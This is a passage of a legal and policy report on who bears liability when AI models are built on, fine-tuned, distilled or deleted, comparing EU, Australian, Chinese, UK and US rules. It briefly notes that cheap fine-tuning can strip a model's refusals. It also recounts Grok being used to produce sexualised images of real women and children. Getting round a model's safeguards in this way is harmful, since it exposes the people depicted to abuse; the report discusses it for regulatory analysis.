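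European data protection authorities have a similar power. The EDPB lists milder measures, such as a fine, a temporary ban on processing or the deletion of part of a dataset. If deleting part isn't possible, an authority may order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model or both. It has to consider whether this is proportionate, given the seriousness of the breach, the risk to people, the amount of personal data, and the cost and feasibility of alternatives such as retraining.

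The EDPB's list of factors doesn't mention deployers who would lose a product, but the list isn't exhaustive. A supplier with thousands of customers could therefore argue that deleting its model would hurt many businesses that did nothing wrong. As a result, the suppliers whose breaches spread furthest might be the least likely to be ordered to delete their models.

The Munich court's narrower order against OpenAI forbids the company to copy the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany, but doesn't require it to destroy a model. OpenAI could comply by removing the lyrics from the weights or by moving the weights abroad. Removing the lyrics is difficult because unlearning often fails, and an output filter would leave the stored copy in place. Moving the weights might not be enough, because the court held in *GEMA v Suno* that offering the model to the German public was a separate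 infringement.

The effect of a deletion order on other products depends on how companies get the model:

| How the company uses the model | If its supplier has to delete the model |
|---|---|
| Through the supplier's interface | The product stops working until the company switches to another model |
| As a downloaded copy | The file still works, but the company may need to stop using it if the copy is itself unlawful |
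| As a fine-tuned version | The same applies, because the new weights started from the old ones |
| As a "student" trained on the model's outputs | It still works, and its legal position is less clear because it never contained the original weights |

An order normally binds only the company it names. A data protection authority could still act separately against a deployer that keeps using personal data in a downloaded model. The EDPB notes that the developer may have to tell organisations that received the data when it is erased. For an open-weight model with millions of downloads, the developer wouldn't know whom to tell.

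### What the recruitment company should do

Suppose the recruitment company sells its CV-screening tool to employers in Germany. It probably can't find out for itself whether its supplier trained the model lawfully, but it can read what the supplier discloses about its sources and search for rulings against the supplier. It should do this before choosing a model and keep a dated record, because the EDPB expects a deployer to be able to show that it made an appropriate check.

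A company that builds a tool on a supplier's model cannot assume that the weights are free of personal data or copyrighted works. It should ask the supplier for evidence of any claim that the model is anonymous, then try to extract personal details from its own tool. If it has fine-tuned the model on CVs, it needs a legal basis for using them and has to repeat the tests. Both the Hamburg data protection authority and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would hold it responsible for the data in those CVs, even if the supplier acted lawfully.

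The supplier's breach is more likely to affect the company if the company downloads the model's weights. If the weights contain copies of songs, the Munich court's reasoning implies that a company storing them on a German server is also making a copy, even if its tool only scores CVs. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* warns that rightsholders can seek injunctions and damages from companies that use AI as well as from suppliers. If the company instead uses the model through the supplier's interface, the supplier stores the weights, and a tool that scores CVs is unlikely to print song lyrics. The company's larger legal risk is then that the tool reveals personal data.

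Using the model through an interface does leave the company more exposed to a sudden shutdown. The company could ask the supplier to promise advance notice, a replacement model and compensation for legal claims, although a small customer may not get any of these. It should also keep a set of test CVs and know which other models its tool could run on. Before using a replacement, it would have to repeat its bias tests and set new cut-off scores.

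## What the law requires of suppliers, and when the duty passes to others

Laws on generative AI must define a supplier's duties and who counts as the supplier once another company has changed the model or built a product on it. Australia places duties on whoever provides a service to users. The European Union also places separate duties on whoever provides the model. As a result, different companies can be responsible for the same flaw in the two jurisdictions.

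### Australia's 2024 standard for online services

The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect in December 2024. It applies to a broad category that includes most websites and apps other than social media and messaging services. Companies based outside Australia are also covered if people in Australia use their services. The standard deals with child sexual exploitation, terrorism, crime, violence and drugs, but not with social bias, leaked personal data or copyright.

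| Category | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High impact generative AI | Services that can generate sexually explicit or banned material | Prevent, test for and detect the worst material |
| Model distribution platform | Sites where users can upload models for others | Set terms for uploaders; act on misuse; handle complaints |
| Enterprise service | Services for organisations, including suppliers of pre-trained models that businesses build into their own products | Give the Commissioner documents on request; report certain changes |

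A high-impact service must stop its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, test its models regularly for that risk and fix any problems it finds. It must be able to detect CSAM automatically in training data, prompts and outputs, and must make AI-generated material distinguishable from other material. These duties resemble the pledges companies made to Thorn in 2024, but a regulator can enforce them.

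A company can avoid the whole list by making its product safer, because a service isn't in the high-impact category if its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial". This sensibly rewards safety by design, although the standard gives no figure for an immaterial risk.

The treatment of enterprise services is harder to defend. Suppose a developer sells its model only to businesses, and a small firm uses it to build a public image generator. The developer is in the lowest risk tier and has no duty under the standard to scan its training data or test the model. The small firm has both duties, but it has never seen the data. A note to the rule lets a provider without enough visibility or control rely on whatever other measures it has. This is fair to the small firm, but it can leave nobody responsible for cleaning the data. The problem doesn't arise if the developer itself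 also offers a high-impact service to the public.

Platforms have different duties. Their terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that someone will use a model to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If a platform learns that an uploader has broken this rule, it must enforce its terms, and in court it must produce evidence of what it did. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore have a duty only through its contract with the platform.

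Some platforms also let visitors run the models on the site. Under the standard, these sites still count as distribution platforms, so they must deter and disrupt attempts to generate abuse material but have no specific duty to test models or scan training data. This seems a mistake, because they control prompts and outputs just as any other image generator does.

### The duty of care that will replace the standard

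On 25 November 2026, Australia's parliament passed a much broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act. It covers AI chatbots, among other services, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), covered services that let users generate material with AI and share it through other online services. It made both those who provide a service and those in a position to control it from day to day responsible, so one company's duty wouldn't end just because another company had the same duty.

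Under the draft, a responsible company had to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". What was practicable depended on the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, the available remedies, their cost and effect on privacy, and what the company knew or ought reasonably to have known. A company therefore couldn't protect itself by choosing not to test its model. Providers had to assess their risks in writing at least once a year, and again before any change that could create new risks.

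Parliament seems to have changed the main test. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the law as requiring services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), covers the clarity of the standard.

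*A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), which the Australian Government released in May, sets out the government's approach to how much the law expects of a company in the middle of a supply chain. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the government accepted that measures should be proportionate to the risk and to a service's opportunity to address it "in the chain of service provision". This is close to the Communications Alliance's argument that a company's duties should depend on how much control it has.

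The maximum penalty rose before the bill passed. Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms* gives the draft's maximum of 60,000 penalty units as A$21.84 million. Australian courts can generally fine a company five times the amount for an individual, which explains the A$109.2 million in Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. The Greens then negotiated a maximum of 5% of global revenue. ABC News describes this as an increase from A$109 million, while Information Age gives both figures. If the higher of the two applies, the maximum exceeds A$109.2 million only for companies with global revenue above about A$2.2 billion.

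The Greens also obtained a right for individuals to sue. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) says this could help people claim damages for recognised psychological harm from addictive features or harmful content. Most coverage focuses on social media (e.g. Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*), but Information Age says the right extends to harm from AI services. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), points out that the original proposal aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to claim compensation afterwards.

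This law probably wouldn't help a job applicant rejected by a biased CV-screening tool. The draft's list of serious harms includes child abuse, threats, terrorism and encouragement of suicide, but not discrimination in hiring. The communications minister has also said the law won't cover low-risk small businesses.

Under the draft's timetable, the duty starts 12 months after the bill becomes law. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported in early December 2026 that the first powers were already in force. If Parliament kept the timetable, the duty should begin in late November or early December 2027. The draft also repeals the provisions behind the 2024 standard on the day the duty starts.

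The repeal would replace a short list of specific AI duties with a general duty covering more kinds of harm. It would remove the explicit requirement to detect CSAM in training data. The Commissioner could set binding requirements for risk assessments, including benchmarks, and publish guidelines on the rest. Whether suppliers still have to check their training data may depend on how she uses these powers.

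Critics worry more about the law's breadth. The US ambassador said that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. This concern is reasonable for AI suppliers, since crude filters have already removed harmless text about minorities from training data. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election, so the duty may not last long.

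### Europe's duties on the model itself

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required their providers to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- publish a summary of the content used for training;
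- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs.

Providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to meet the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy.

The second duty partly addresses the accountability horizon, because a customer can learn about a model's limitations without inspecting it. The training summary is less useful for finding a particular flaw. Under the Commission's template, developers list the largest web domains they scraped, not every page, so Priya Nair couldn't use the summary to find out whether the model had trained on her contact details.

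These duties mostly require disclosure, so a developer could comply with all four and still supply a model that associates engineering with men. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models (including with adversarial attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

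Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its copyright chapter calls for technical measures against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material, which the Act does not explicitly require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

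### When a customer becomes the provider

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification. For example, it has to document its own training data, but not the original developer's.

The recruitment company will never come close to that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

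*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. If the company retrains the same weights, *N* stays the same and only the number of tokens matters. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training, so a third is about 5.7 trillion. At 1,000 tokens per CV, the company would need 5.7 billion CVs, or roughly one for every adult in the world.

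Compute is a poor guide to danger, though it is easy to measure. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals, and fine-tuning takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. The threshold protects small companies from unsuitable paperwork, but it also means that a company that weakens a model's refusals in this way usually has no duties under this part of the Act.

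The Act's separate rules on high-risk systems partly close this gap. They cover software for screening job applicants, so the recruitment company would be the provider of a high-risk system even if it adapted the underlying model only by writing a prompt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that such providers have to consider risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They also have to check any data they use for training or testing for possible bias. These duties have a separate timetable, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it.

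Responsibility can also pass to a customer that changes a product's purpose. If a company turns a general chatbot system into a tool for ranking applicants, Article 25 makes that company the provider of the high-risk system. The original provider normally has to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out such a use. Such a ban can therefore limit the original provider's legal duties, but it is a weak safeguard on its own.

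### Compensation for defective software in Europe

EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, although courts can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too complex or the manufacturer withholds it. Blycha and colleagues explain that, under Article 7, a court assessing a defect considers reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

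The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. A base model could plausibly count as a component of the CV-screening tool. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can itself become the manufacturer. The Directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The Directive could make upstream suppliers much more careful about physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but it does little about the flaws that matter most in hiring. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. A privacy breach, discrimination or purely financial loss isn't enough on its own. An applicant rejected because of a biased score would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

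### China's numerical tests for training data

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to organisations that offer such services to the public, including through an interface. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out unusually specific tests. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025, but the figures below are from the 2024 document.

| What the provider checks | Required result |
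|---|---|
| A source of training data | Reject it if more than 5% is unlawful or harmful |
| At least 4,000 training items, by hand | At least 96% acceptable |
| At least 10% of the training data, by software | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |

"Harmful" includes political content that the government forbids, as well as discrimination and violations of privacy. The document also told anyone who builds a service on another company's base model to use one registered with the authorities. The base model must therefore be checked before others can build on it, so a small company doesn't have to investigate the original training data itself.

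An auditor can check these numbers much more easily than a promise to act "as appropriate", but tests on random samples can miss rare, extremely harmful material. If confirmed abuse images were as rare as in LAION-5B, a random sample of 4,000 entries would have about a 0.07% chance of including one, and the dataset would pass a 5% limit. Hash matching every file is a much better safeguard against known abuse images.

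### Narrower rules in the UK and the US

The UK government's product safety standards for generative AI in schools cover filtering, monitoring, security, privacy and testing. A school's supplier may depend on a model developer for some of this, but the standards require the supplier to make sure that the whole product meets them. This gives the school one company to hold responsible, although a small supplier may struggle to get evidence from a large developer.

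In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised developers and child protection organisations test whether models can generate CSAM. The proposal addresses a problem faced by Creţu and colleagues, who had to use images of children wearing glasses instead of CSAM. The change was to be made through the Crime and Policing Bill, which also included an offence of possessing or supplying AI models designed to make CSAM. Australia's September draft was more limited, allowing the Commissioner to use a false identity to generate material with AI only if making that material wasn't a crime.

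In the United States, much of the law on developers comes from the states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Another California law requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI that they offer to the public. Under that law, a company also counts as a developer if its fine-tuning materially changes how a system performs. The European threshold is based instead on the computing power used for fine-tuning. The federal government has resisted state laws like these, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state rules on AI.

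American courts may also hold a hiring vendor liable for its own tool. In July 2024, a federal court in California let *Mobley v Workday* proceed on the claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not find that the software discriminated. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot it had deployed was responsible for its own statements.

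### How the rules apply to four companies

The Australian column below refers to the 2024 standard, and the European column to the AI Act.

| Company | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment company that only writes prompts | Few duties, because it sells to organisations | Provider of a high-risk system, but not of the model |
| Recruitment company that fine-tunes | The same | The same, unless it passes the compute threshold |
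| Hosting platform | Terms for uploaders, complaints and action on misuse | Usually not the provider of models that others upload |
| Company that distils a model into a smaller one | Depends on the service it offers | May be the provider of a new model |

If the first company offered a public image generator instead, it could be subject to all of Australia's high-impact duties. The standard doesn't distinguish between prompting and fine-tuning, because its focus is what the service can produce.

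The distiller is the most difficult case. In Europe, its duties depend partly on whether its student model is general enough and how much computing power went into it. A model that only scores CVs wouldn't count as general-purpose. Regulators can include the generation of synthetic data when they add up training compute. The Act doesn't require a distiller to prove that the teacher's developer respected the law, and a closed teacher's training data would be very hard to check. In Australia, a distiller with a high-impact service has to scan its training data, including the teacher's outputs. A scan could find an illegal image, but not the hidden traits that can pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers.

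### What enforcement has achieved so far

The 2024 Australian standard has changed some companies' behaviour. eSafety announced in November 2025 that a company behind several popular "nudify" services had blocked Australians from using them after receiving a formal warning. The services had attracted about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. After pressure from the regulator, Hugging Face also changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce the risk of their models being used to make child sexual exploitation material.

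Neither response shows that harm has fallen. Some of the 100,000 visits may now go to another website. Hugging Face's new terms will make a difference only if uploaders change their behaviour or the platform removes dangerous models. A better test would be to count how many such models Australians can still find and how often people report abuse images made with them.

The most prominent test came in January 2026, when users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI, which develops Grok, had not signed Thorn's pledges.

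Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. X had already limited image generation to paying users and then announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. Public and political pressure led to these changes before the British or European investigation reached a decision.

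Ofcom and the Commission acted under laws on online platforms rather than laws on AI models. They could use these laws against X because xAI's model was part of the social network. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. A supplier could therefore face an investigation over one version of its product but not another, even if both used the same model.

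Australia's new power to act against "nudify" services might not have helped either. It applies to apps and websites used or designed mainly to generate fake nude images. Grok has many other uses, so the power probably wouldn't cover it. The broader duty of care should cover a chatbot like Grok, but it hadn't taken effect in January 2026.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's models and agents, including an incident at Hugging Face in July. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. If the court accepts the first claim, a developer could be liable for how it tests a model as well as for what it releases.
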